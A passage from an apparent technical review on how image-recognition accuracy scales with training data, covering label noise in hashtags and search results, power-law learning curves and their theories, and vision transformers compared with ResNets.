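Noisier data still required more correct labels. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. For the same amount of training data, clean labels always gave better results. The Facebook group replaced correct labels, which is a harsher test than adding noise to a fixed set of them.

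Rolnick and colleagues attribute the tolerance of label noise to averaging over a batch, which lets the updates from random labels roughly cancel out. In their experiments, networks tolerated more noise with larger batches, up to 256 images. The Facebook group used batches of 8,064 images, which should have helped for the same reason.

### How much a noisy image is worth

Search results provide a more realistic test because their mistakes are not random. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015), Krause, Sapp and colleagues searched Google Images for species of bird, butterfly and moth, types of aircraft and breeds of dog. They removed any pictures that resembled the test photographs and trained on all the rest, 9.8 million pictures in 26,458 categories.

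Some of the pictures showed the wrong kind of thing, such as a map of where a bird lives or a T-shirt with a dog on it. These made up 34% of a sample of the butterfly and moth results. Others showed a bird, but of the wrong species. The researchers reduced the second kind of mistake by discarding every picture that appeared in the results for more than one category. The table compares, in per cent, training on these pictures with training on the checked photographs that came with each test.

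| Test | Checked photographs | All search results | After discarding ambiguous pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 84.4 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| 500 species of bird | 78.2 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| 100 types of aircraft | 88.1 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| 120 breeds of dog | 80.6 | 78.5 | 78.4 |

Networks trained on search results did better than those trained on checked photographs on two tests and worse on the dogs. On the 500 birds, they did equally well once the ambiguous pictures were removed. There were many more search results than checked photographs, so this doesn't show that unchecked pictures are as good as checked ones. Krause and colleagues estimated that one search result for the 200 birds was about half as useful as a checked photograph, so some 11,800 search results would replace the 5,994 checked ones. Collecting that many is still less work, because labelling a bird correctly takes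 an expert or several careful amateurs.

Training first on nearly 11,000 species, and then on the 200 in the test, raised accuracy from 89.0% to 91.9%. As with the longer list of hashtags, the network benefited from learning distinctions that the test didn't require. The same step slightly reduced accuracy on aircraft, where there were only 409 types to learn from.

Attempts to remove the maps and T-shirts did not improve the results. The researchers suggest that such pictures matter less because the test contains nothing like them. Rolnick and colleagues similarly found that adding randomly labelled pictures of other things to CIFAR-10 did about half as much damage as adding mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. Many irrelevant hashtags may be fairly harmless for the same reason.

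### Mistakes that people share

Hashtags depend on the person as well as the picture. In *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision*, Veit, Nickel and colleagues (2017) describe them as a form of self-expression. One user may put #rock on pictures of concerts and another on pictures of cliffs. The researchers trained networks on 50.6 million Flickr photographs and measured how often a network's top prediction was one of the tags the user had chosen.

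| Information used | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| The photograph | 29.2% |
| The user's most frequent tags | 38.1% |
| The photograph and the user | 43.7% |

A program that repeated the user's favourite tags without using the photograph therefore beat a network that used only the photograph. Some of this advantage is specific to Flickr, where the most common tags included #california and #travel, which a person who uses them once is likely to use again.

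For a network that doesn't know who posted a picture, one user's tagging habits resemble the scattered mistakes in the hoverfly example. Most of these habits should average out over hundreds of thousands of users, but those that many users share will not. If most people who post concert pictures tag them #rock, the network learns to tag concerts #rock, and training on more photographs strengthens that association.

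Even random labelling errors can do damage that the usual tests miss. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet after replacing up to 30% of the labels with random ones, then ran linear probes on 14 other data sets. The probes did slightly better with 5% or 10% of the labels wrong than with clean labels, but did worse with more noise.

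However, even 5% noise reduced accuracy when the test pictures differed in style from those used to train the probe, for example when a classifier trained on photographs had to recognise sketches. More noise reduced it further. Similar experiments with image captions showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that noise made the network spread its features over more dimensions. They think this helps a classifier at first, but that the features most useful for unfamiliar pictures become weaker. An extended version, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), adds larger networks and other types of noise and again reports both helpful and harmful effects.

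The Facebook group's noise test used ImageNet photographs both to train the probe and to score it, so it would not have detected this kind of damage. The losses it measured, of 1 and 2 points, may therefore understate the harm from wrong tags.

### New photographs against repeated ones

Four years after the first study, some of the same researchers returned to hashtags with newer networks in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022). They collected 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. They started with tags that users in the United States had posted and kept those that WordNet lists as animals, plants, food, events or physical objects, which removed place names such as #newyork. They then merged the remaining hashtags, about 75,000, into 27,000 labels.

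They also did more to even out how often each tag appeared in training. Photographs with a tag that appeared on fewer than 5,000 pictures came up about 100 times as often as they otherwise would, and made up 30% of the training material. In a trial with 100 million photographs, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 76.6%, and the longer tag list raised it to 77.0%. When photographs with rare tags made up 70% of the material, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

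The best network reached 88.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, 3.2 points above the record from 2018. It was a vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. The same design had reached 88.6% after training on JFT-300M, which has a twelfth as many photographs. The two training runs differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a network learns less from a hashtag than from one of Google's labels. Singh and colleagues remark that the two collections seem to supply about the same amount of information.

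Their most informative experiment on the effect of data volume is in an appendix. They showed every network 2 billion images, counting repeats, and varied only the number of distinct photographs. They scored the networks using linear probes on ImageNet.

| Unique images | Passes | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 8 | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| 0.4 billion | 4 | 83.8% | 83.5% |
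| 0.7 billion | 2 | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 1 | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Training on seven times as many photographs made no real difference, and the same was true of two smaller networks. New photographs helped no more than repeated ones, at least while each picture was shown no more than eight times. The researchers suggest that the networks had not yet learned all they could from the smaller sets.

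At the upper end of the 2018 learning curve, between 350 million and 3.5 billion photographs, training got longer as the number of images grew. The 2022 experiment suggests that much of the gain there came from the longer training. It doesn't settle the matter, because the longest run in 2018 showed the network 7 billion images, counting repeats, and a network trained for that long on a small set might have run out of things to learn.

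Hashtags also allowed researchers to test a network on ImageNet without training it on any ImageNet pictures. In zero-shot classification, a network sorts images into classes named only in words, without training examples for the task. Singh and colleagues used WordNet to match their tags to ImageNet's categories, then used the tag probabilities to choose a category for each picture. Their best network classified 65.1% of the test pictures correctly. Accuracy rose to 75.3% after they adjusted the probabilities so that every category came up equally often. The adjustment used no test labels, but it required having all the test pictures at once and knowing that the categories were equally common.

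The matching also exposed some shared mistakes that more data can't fix. ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called a crane, but Instagram has one tag, #crane, for both. The list included #rip because clothes can have a rip, but users mostly use it to mean "rest in peace", and the network predicted it more often for pictures of elderly people.

Starting from English tags also had a drawback. On a collection of household photographs from around the world, the network was more accurate for the United States and Europe than for most other places. Accuracy varied less on a much larger set from Meta (formerly Facebook), where it was between 65% and 70% in all 15 countries.

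### Xray-Visual and the return to captions

By 2026 Meta was using hashtag prediction as one stage of a longer training process. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes networks for images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. The networks first learn to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which needs no labels, then to predict hashtags, and finally to match images and videos with their captions.

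The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the data. The abstract lists more than 15 billion image-text pairs and 10 billion video-hashtag pairs, but the section on data collection lists about 10 billion and 5 billion, respectively, in the final sets. The larger video figure may combine two sets of 5 billion, one with tags for objects and one that adds tags for actions. The paper doesn't explain the difference for images. A chart of the training data shows a total of 26 billion images and videos.

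The best network reached 89.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 83.6% for the best probe in 2018. It had 2 billion parameters and had also trained on a separate web collection. With Meta's own images alone, it reached 89.1% according to the paper's text and 89.2% according to its table. The network, the training method and the labels had all changed since 2018, so the 5.7-point improvement can't be credited to the volume of data.

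Comparing the training stages gives some idea of what the hashtags contributed. A smaller network scored 87.1% on ImageNet after the hashtag stage and 87.3% after the captions. It had therefore learned most of what it needed for ImageNet before it trained on any captions, although the researchers didn't test captions without the hashtag stage.

Evening out common and rare concepts had a much larger effect. The group counted how often each word appeared in the captions, then used fewer pairs with common words and more with rare ones. ImageNet accuracy for a small network trained from scratch rose from 65.4% to 72.7%. In a separate test, removing pairs whose text didn't fit the image, together with a small change to the training targets, added only about 1 point. Uneven concept frequency seems to have been a bigger problem than wrong text, as the 2018 experiments had suggested for hashtags.

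Mishra and colleagues also varied the number of unique examples from 1 billion to 5 billion, with training fixed at 500,000 steps. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose across the whole range. This seems to contradict the 2022 result, but these networks were larger, learned from captions and faced a different test. The paper doesn't give the batch size for these runs, so it isn't clear how often the smaller sets repeated. Networks may also learn more from each new image when it has a caption, because captions vary far more than tags from a fixed list.

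ImageNet scores were a poor guide to performance on some of Meta's own tasks. When the group switched to a language model to process captions, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.2% to 77.1%, but the score for matching Instagram videos with related advertisements rose from 62.4 to 67.0.

The group also replaced users' captions with ones written by another AI model. This made the network better at finding a video's description, but its accuracy at recognising human actions fell by 4%. They attributed the loss to the missing hashtags, which often named the action when the generated caption did not. Training on both the generated captions and the hashtags recovered the lost accuracy.

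## How error falls with the number of examples, and why

The learning curves of 2017 and 2018 were roughly log-linear, but accuracy cannot keep rising that way for ever. A network with 80% accuracy that gained 1.5 points with every doubling would pass 100% after 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as much data. A power law for the error avoids this problem:

error = a·n^−b + c

Here n is the number of training examples. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited examples, for instance because some test images have the wrong label. The rest, a·n^−b, is the reducible error. The constant a sets its overall size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it falls.

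Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, which is about 7 times the data when b = 0.35 and about 20,000 times when b = 0.07. The floor doesn't shrink, so if a network has 20% error and a floor of 5%, halving its reducible error would bring the total to 12.5%, not 10%.

A power law with a small exponent can look log-linear. If n is measured relative to the smallest training set, n^−b equals e^(−b·ln n), which is close to 1 − b·ln n while b·ln n is small, so the curve is nearly straight when n is on a logarithmic axis. If the reducible error starts at 40% and b = 0.07, five successive doublings reduce it by 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.6 points. Chance differences between training runs could easily hide such a small decline in the gains, and the 2017 curve covered only about five doublings. With b = 0.35, the gains would be 8.6, 6.8, 5.3, 4.2 and 3.3 points, and the bend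 in the curve would be obvious.

### Exponents for images, speech and language

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for several tasks, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained networks on parts of each data set, roughly doubling the size at each step, and looked for the network size that worked best on each part. For images, they trained ResNets with 89,000 to 121 million parameters on 1 to 800 pictures from each ImageNet category.

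They divide a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has too few examples to do much better than guessing. On ImageNet, this meant fewer than about 25 pictures per category. In the second, the power-law region, error falls steadily. In the third, the curve should flatten as it approaches the floor, but they saw this only in toy problems. The last column of the table assumes no floor.

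| Task and score | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy loss | 0.350 | 7 times |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 to 0.095 | 1,500 to 1,600 times |
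| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so these tasks needed far more data than expected. The exponent also depends on how error is scored, how network size is chosen and which formula is fitted. The same ImageNet networks gave 0.309 when only their first guess counted and 0.488 when any of their top five guesses could be correct. In translation, two networks of fixed size gave 0.36 and 0.30 when the formula included an error floor, but choosing the best network size for each amount of data gave 0.128.

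Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better network design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. In speech and word prediction, quite different designs gave nearly the same exponent. For images, however, the researchers tried only ResNets, which level off sooner than some newer designs.

Larger training sets also required larger networks. On ImageNet, the best number of parameters grew as the 0.573 power of the number of images, so ten times the images required about 3.7 times the parameters. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours.

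### Predicting large runs from small ones

Because data and network size limit each other, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted both with one formula:

error ≈ a·n^−b + d·m^−e + c

where m is the number of parameters, and d and e do for network size what a and b do for data. When the network is small, the second term dominates and extra images hardly help. When the images are few, a larger network hardly helps. The group also added a correction for very small training sets, where the error cannot exceed that of random guessing.

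They tested the formula on six image data sets and three collections of text. For ImageNet, they fitted it to runs with at most an eighth of the images and a sixteenth of the parameters, then used it to predict the error of the larger runs. The predictions were off by 4.5% of the true error on average, or about 1.4 percentage points for an error of 30%. Predictions were poor when the small runs did barely better than guessing.

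Their exponent for ImageNet top-1 error was 0.75, far above the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues had found with a formula that had no floor. The floor alone could account for the difference. If the error is 50% and the floor is 19%, then with b = 0.75, ten times the data cuts the 31 reducible points to 5.5, for a total error of 24.5%. Fitting a power law without a floor to the same two results, 50% and 24.5%, would give an exponent of 0.31. After another tenfold increase in data, the formula with a floor predicts an error of 20%, while the one without predicts 12%.

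The fitted values of Rosenfeld and colleagues also imply an error floor of about 19% for ImageNet. Networks with other designs and more training data have since brought the error below 12%, so the fitted floor was a limit of one ResNet design and training method, not of the task. The group also made 90 passes through every subset of ImageNet, so networks with more images trained for longer, as in the 2017 experiment with JFT-300M.

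A good fit doesn't prove that the curve is a power law. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) describes a study in which a logarithm, an arctangent and a root function also fitted learning curves well. Each function nearly always either overestimated or underestimated how much data a task would need. The paper also describes work in which researchers made error fall faster than a power law by choosing which examples to keep.

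### An exponent from three runs

*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (Wickrema, Mace and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of only 0.03 for satellite images. The measurement is too weak to establish that halving the loss would take about 10 billion times as many images, as this exponent implies.

A group at the American research organisation MITRE trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on six sets of satellite scenes. Three of the six runs got stuck at a high loss, and the group left them out because they didn't follow the smooth trend of the others. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the remaining three results had an R² of 0.94 (1 is a perfect fit). With all six, R² was 0.18. A line has two adjustable numbers, so three points provide almost no test of it, especially after the researchers removed the points that didn't fit.

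The formula in the paper includes a floor, but fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the loss assumes that the floor is zero. The network's task was to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which nobody could do perfectly, so the real floor may be high and the real exponent much larger than the fitted one. The loss also measures how well the network restores pixels, not how often it labels an image correctly. The range of data is unclear too, because the paper gives the largest set as 100,000 scenes in one place and a million in another. Loss did fall slightly with more data in the three runs that worked.

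### Covering a surface with examples

One explanation for power laws treats pictures as points on a surface. A typical colour image given to a network is 224 pixels square and contains about 150,000 numbers, but most combinations of numbers look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as viewing angle, lighting and shape, and the number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension, d. Training examples are scattered over this d-dimensional surface, and the network has to estimate the answers between them.

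Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The distance therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d). Between examples, a network with the usual units draws roughly straight lines. If the true answer curves smoothly, the gap between a straight line and the curve grows with the square of the distance. The usual losses grow with the square of that gap, so overall the loss grows with the fourth power of the distance. This gives n^(−4/d), or

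b ≈ 4/d

An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions and an exponent of 0.07 to about 57.

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived this rule for the number of parameters, which limits how finely a network can divide the surface. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring pictures in the output of the network's last hidden layer. The rule worked well on CIFAR-10 and on artificial tasks, where they could set the dimension. On three other small image sets, the power laws were less clear. For a language model, the exponent implied 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. They regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, so the language result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

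In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the number of examples. Their exponents again matched 4/d on artificial tasks, but the researchers describe the relationship on standard image sets as "less clear". Two of their other experiments support the idea more indirectly. The exponent didn't visibly change when they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, into fewer, broader ones, but it changed a lot when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures. Both results make sense if the exponent depends on how the pictures vary and not on how people divide them into classes. They also fit the finding by Huh and colleagues that merging ImageNet's categories did little harm to the features a network learned.

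The theory assumes that the right answer changes smoothly from one picture to the next. It is little help in predicting the error on a kind of object that the training set doesn't contain.

### Rare concepts, learned one at a time

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, started from missing concepts instead. He studied a learner that only memorises. Each example shows one concept, and the learner answers correctly if it has met that concept before and makes an error if it hasn't. Suppose concept k makes up a share p_k of all examples. The chance that the next example shows it is p_k, and the chance that none of the n training examples did is (1 − p_k)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up over all concepts gives

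expected error = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n

With ten equally common concepts, the error after n examples is 0.9^n, which drops below 1% after 44 examples. That is much faster than a power law. But if the concepts' shares have a long tail, falling with rank k as k^−(1+α), the error falls as a power law with exponent b = α/(1 + α).

Suppose, for example, that each photograph has one hashtag, and that the kth most common hashtag appears on a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all photographs. The most common hashtag is then on half of them, the next on a sixth and the third on a twelfth. These shares fall roughly as 1/k², so α = 1 and b = 0.5.

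A collection of 10,000 photographs should contain most tags down to about rank 100, because the tag of rank 100 appears on one photograph in 10,100. All the rarer tags together cover about 1% of photographs, which is roughly the learner's error rate. With a million photographs, the learner sees most tags down to about rank 1,000, and the rarer tags cover 0.1%. So with a hundred times as many photographs, the learner learns ten times as many tags and makes a tenth as many errors.

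The table compares this case with a longer tail, in which the shares fall only as 1/rank^1.1 and the most common tag appears on 7% of photographs. The figures come from Hutter's approximation, which is slightly more exact than the reasoning above.

| Photographs | Error if shares fall as rank^−2 | Error if shares fall as rank^−1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.09% | 34% |

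With the longer tail, b is only 0.09, because so many photographs carry tags that are individually rare. For an exponent of 0.35, the shares would have to fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank^1.5.

If the number of concepts is finite, the power law eventually ends. Hutter also applied the formula to words from a book and found that the fit got worse as n grew, because a text contains a limited number of different words. He calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", but thinks it captures at least one true reason for power laws. Unlike his model, a real network can often use what it has learned about one concept to recognise a similar one.

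In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a version for networks, in which a network learns separate skills, starting with those most often useful, and each skill needs a minimum number of examples. They trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, a few of them common and many rare. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, at different points, while the average error fell smoothly. But the exponents did not exactly match the predictions, and the error often fell faster with more data than the theory allowed.

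There is less evidence from real tasks. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 correct predictions by a small language model into groups that seemed to depend on the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. For most words, larger models improved gradually instead of in one jump. The theory can explain this only if predicting a typical word takes several skills.

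The model also predicts that error falls more slowly with the number of examples than with the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues write that most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues fit this pattern. But the exponents that Rosenfeld and colleagues published show error falling faster with examples than with parameters in eight of the nine data sets. Such exponents depend heavily on the fitted floor, as the ImageNet example shows, and Michaud and colleagues consider the evidence too messy to decide the question.

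The best evidence that rarity matters for photographs comes from Facebook's hashtag experiments, where repeating pictures with rare tags in the training data raised ImageNet accuracy. This shows that rare concepts cause many errors, but not that they determine the exponent. The ImageNet contest set has a similar number of pictures in every category, yet the error of networks trained on it still follows a power law. If rarity is the cause there, it must be the rarity of certain kinds of picture within a category, such as a chair seen from below.

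### Why memorising can help

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels and showed that the networks can memorise individual pictures. In 2019 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that learning from long-tailed data requires such memorisation, which many people had assumed a good learner should avoid.

His argument starts from the rare kinds of picture within each category, many of which appear only once in the training set. A network cannot reliably tell a single unusual chair from a picture that somebody labelled "chair" by mistake. If it ignores both, it will misclassify similar chairs in the test set. Memorising both helps it classify those chairs, and the mislabelled picture does little harm because few test pictures resemble it. Each rare kind accounts for very few new pictures, but there are so many kinds that together they make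 up a noticeable share.

In the hashtag example, a learner that ignores every tag it has seen only once makes 1 + b times as many errors as one that memorises them. With b = 0.5 and 10,000 photographs, its error is 1.33% instead of 0.89%. With the longer tail, where b is 0.09, the error rises from 51% to about 56%.

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on real images in 2020. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a data set, so each picture was used to train only some of them. A picture's memorisation score was how often the networks trained on it labelled it correctly, minus how often the other networks did. If 95% of the networks trained on a picture got it right but only 20% of the others did, the score would be 0.75.

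Many pictures in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had high memorisation scores. Some had wrong or ambiguous labels, and others were unusual examples of their class. Networks trained without the high-scoring pictures were less accurate on the test set. Feldman and Zhang also found test pictures that networks usually got right only if they had trained on one particular memorised picture, and the two pictures often looked very alike. This is direct evidence that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy on new ones. It doesn't show that memorisation produces the power law, since they didn't vary the size of the data set to measure an exponent.

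### Theory since 2022

The two explanations may be partly the same, because a long tail of ever weaker patterns and a surface of a certain dimension could be two descriptions of the same data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) examines data in which the strength of patterns falls as a power of their rank. The intrinsic dimension of such data is inversely related to the exponent of that power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that natural images have power laws of this kind in their spectra.

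The floor, the level at which error stops falling, has received less attention. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the approximation theories explain the slope of the curve but not why it flattens. This is a problem for anyone planning to collect more images, because the floor can affect a forecast more than the exponent does.

Some recent work challenges the idea that a power law in the error needs a power law in the data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's approach to data with a layered structure, just as objects are made of parts and parts are made of edges. In one artificial version of such data, without rare features, the network needs a certain number of examples before it can detect the rules that combine the parts, so its learning curve is S-shaped. Experiments with deep convolutional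 networks confirmed this.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that general mechanisms of learning fix the exponents, while the frequencies of features mainly change the constant a. If that is right, evening out rare and common concepts would lower the curve without making it steeper. The gains in the hashtag experiments are compatible with this, because the Facebook group made that comparison at only one data size. But the proposal is mainly about language models, and the change Bahri and colleagues saw after adding noise to pictures suggests the data can alter the exponent for images.

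Theories of text have made more progress. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) proves a chain of theorems linking the long tail of word frequencies to falling error, but doesn't predict the exponents that researchers observe. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict them with no adjustable numbers, using two measurements of the text: how quickly the connection between words fades with distance, and how much each additional word of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. Their predictions closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model on two collections of text. A labelled photograph has no obvious equivalent of the next word in a sentence, so the method doesn't carry over directly to image classification.

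## Large data sets and networks with fewer built-in assumptions, 2019 to 2023

Hestness and colleagues had used only ResNets to measure their learning curves for images. In 2020, researchers at Google compared ResNets with a design that assumes much less about pictures. The ResNets learned better features when trained on 9 million images, but the new design overtook them when both were trained on 90 million or more. This is a clear case of the amount of data affecting what a network can learn, although later work showed that the number of images the new design needs to overtake ResNets also depends on the training method.

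### What the two designs assume

The small patches and shared weights of a convolutional network build in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in a picture. Both suit photographs, and the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. But the small patches make it hard to relate distant parts of a picture. With filters 3 pixels wide, a unit in the first layer draws on an area 3 pixels across, one in the second layer on 5 and one in the third on 7. Most networks shrink the picture along the way, but without that, relating two points 100 pixels apart would take 50 layers.

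*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* introduced the vision transformer, which adapts a design for processing sentences. It treats a picture as a sequence of patches, much as the original design treats a sentence as a sequence of words.

1. The program cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch contains 768 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values.
2. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector for the patch's position.
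3. An attention layer computes three vectors for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. To update a patch, it compares that patch's query with the keys of all the patches and takes a weighted average of their values.
4. A small fully connected network then processes each patch separately, using the same weights for all of them. Steps 3 and 4 take place 12 times in the smallest version and 32 times in the largest.

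The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

where q is a query, k is a key and d is their length. This is the same calculation that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, so the weights add up to 1. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so a patch can draw on the opposite corner as easily as on its neighbour. The network has to learn from examples when neighbours matter.

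*Scaling MLPs* (2023) stresses that cutting a picture into patches and sharing weights among them still builds in many assumptions that a plain fully connected network lacks. But the position vectors start with no information about the picture's layout. After training, neighbouring patches had similar vectors, and the similarities showed a pattern of rows and columns. Position vectors based on two-dimensional coordinates worked no better than ones based on numbering the patches from 1 to 196. Leaving out the position vectors lowered accuracy on a small ImageNet test from 64.2% to 61.4%.

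### How much ResNets gained from more images

*Big Transfer (BiT)* had already tested what convolutional networks could gain from larger data sets, by training ResNets of five sizes on the ImageNet contest set, the full ImageNet and Google's automatically labelled JFT-300M. Larger networks brought diminishing gains when trained on the contest set, but network size mattered much more with the other two sets, and only the larger networks gained clearly from JFT-300M.

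Larger data sets also needed longer training. The runs with the largest network used about 115 million image presentations for the contest set, 1.3 billion for the full ImageNet and 12 billion for JFT-300M, so comparing their scores doesn't separate the effect of new pictures from that of more training. The researchers also describe two settings that could mislead anyone training on a large data set. Cutting the learning rate too early left the final network significantly worse. So did using too little weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With less weight decay, accuracy rose faster at first, but the weights kept growing, each update changed them proportionally less, and the network ended up less accurate.

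### Where transformers overtook ResNets

The original experiments with the vision transformer used the same three collections. The table compares its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, in per cent, with that of the largest ResNet from *Big Transfer (BiT)*.

| Network | Parameters | Contest set, 1.28 million images | Full ImageNet, 14 million | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ResNet | 928 million | 81.3 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
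| Transformer, Base | 86 million | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Transformer, Large | 307 million | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| Transformer, Huge | 632 million | Not reported | 85.1 | 88.0 |

The ResNet worked with larger pictures than the transformers, so comparisons down a column are rough. Among the transformers, the Large network did worse than the Base network on the contest set, even though the researchers had tuned three settings to limit overfitting, but it did about a point better on the full ImageNet and three points better on JFT-300M. The Base network improved very little from the full ImageNet to JFT-300M. Training again grew with the data, from 384 million presentations on the contest set to 4.2 billion for the Large network on JFT-300M.

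A second experiment used random subsets of JFT-300M, so the type of picture and label stayed the same. The researchers compared a 50-layer ResNet with a slightly faster transformer by training a linear classifier on each network's features, using a few ImageNet pictures per category. The transformer did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same pattern. The researchers deliberately took no extra steps against overfitting on the small subsets, although they did use each network's best score from any point in training. With better measures against overfitting, the transformers might have matched the ResNets with fewer images.

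When data were plentiful, the transformers needed between a half and a quarter of the computation to match the ResNets' average performance on five tests. The researchers also built hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the picture first and passes its output to a transformer. The hybrids were slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but the built-in convolution gave no advantage in the largest runs. After 14 passes through JFT-300M, the Large transformer and its hybrid both scored 87.12% on ImageNet, using about the same amount of computation.

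*MLP-Mixer* replaces attention with fully connected layers that combine the image patches. It seemed to benefit from more training images even more than the vision transformer.

### What the additional images taught

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) looked inside trained networks for the assumptions that had not been built in. An attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. For each head, the researchers measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it took information from, over 5,000 pictures.

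In transformers trained on JFT-300M, some heads in the lowest layers drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole picture. The heads that drew on nearby patches produced features similar to those in the early layers of a ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as heads drew on more distant patches. When the same large transformers were trained only on the ImageNet contest set, their lowest layers did not learn to focus on nearby patches, and their accuracy was much lower.

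This suggests that the transformers had to learn from JFT-300M something that convolutional networks have from the start. It doesn't prove that local attention caused the higher accuracy, because the two collections also differ in their labels and pictures. Raghu and colleagues say only that local features may be important.

### Three billion images

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, continued the experiment with JFT-3B, an enlarged version of JFT-300M with nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 labels. They trained transformers with 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters on collections of several sizes, and published the scores after different lengths of training. The table uses these scores to compare transformers with 303 million parameters that received the same number of images, counting repeats. The scores are percentage accuracy on ImageNet,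 using a linear classifier trained on ten pictures per category.

| Image presentations | 30 million unique images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 49.6 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 490 million | 69.3 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 72.2 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| 4.9 billion | 70.6 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| 16.4 billion | 67.2 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

Early in training, the size of the collection made no consistent difference. By 1.6 billion presentations, the network with 30 million images had gone through them 55 times and was almost 5 points behind. Its accuracy then fell, a sign of overfitting. At 1.6 billion presentations, the network with 300 million images had made only about five passes and matched those with more. This agrees with the hashtag experiment of Singh and colleagues, in which new photographs were no better than repeats for up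 to eight passes. After 16.4 billion presentations, 300 million images were no longer enough either, but tripling the collection from 1 billion to 3 billion added only half a point.

The smallest transformers did not benefit from the extra images. One with 5.5 million parameters scored between 51.6% and 52.2% after 16.4 billion image presentations, whichever collection it was trained on. It needed nearly 100 times as many presentations as the 303-million-parameter network to reach the same accuracy on this test, or about 20 times as many after both networks were fine-tuned. Zhai and colleagues found that the lowest error for a given amount of computation followed a power law with a floor, but only if the network grew along with the computation.

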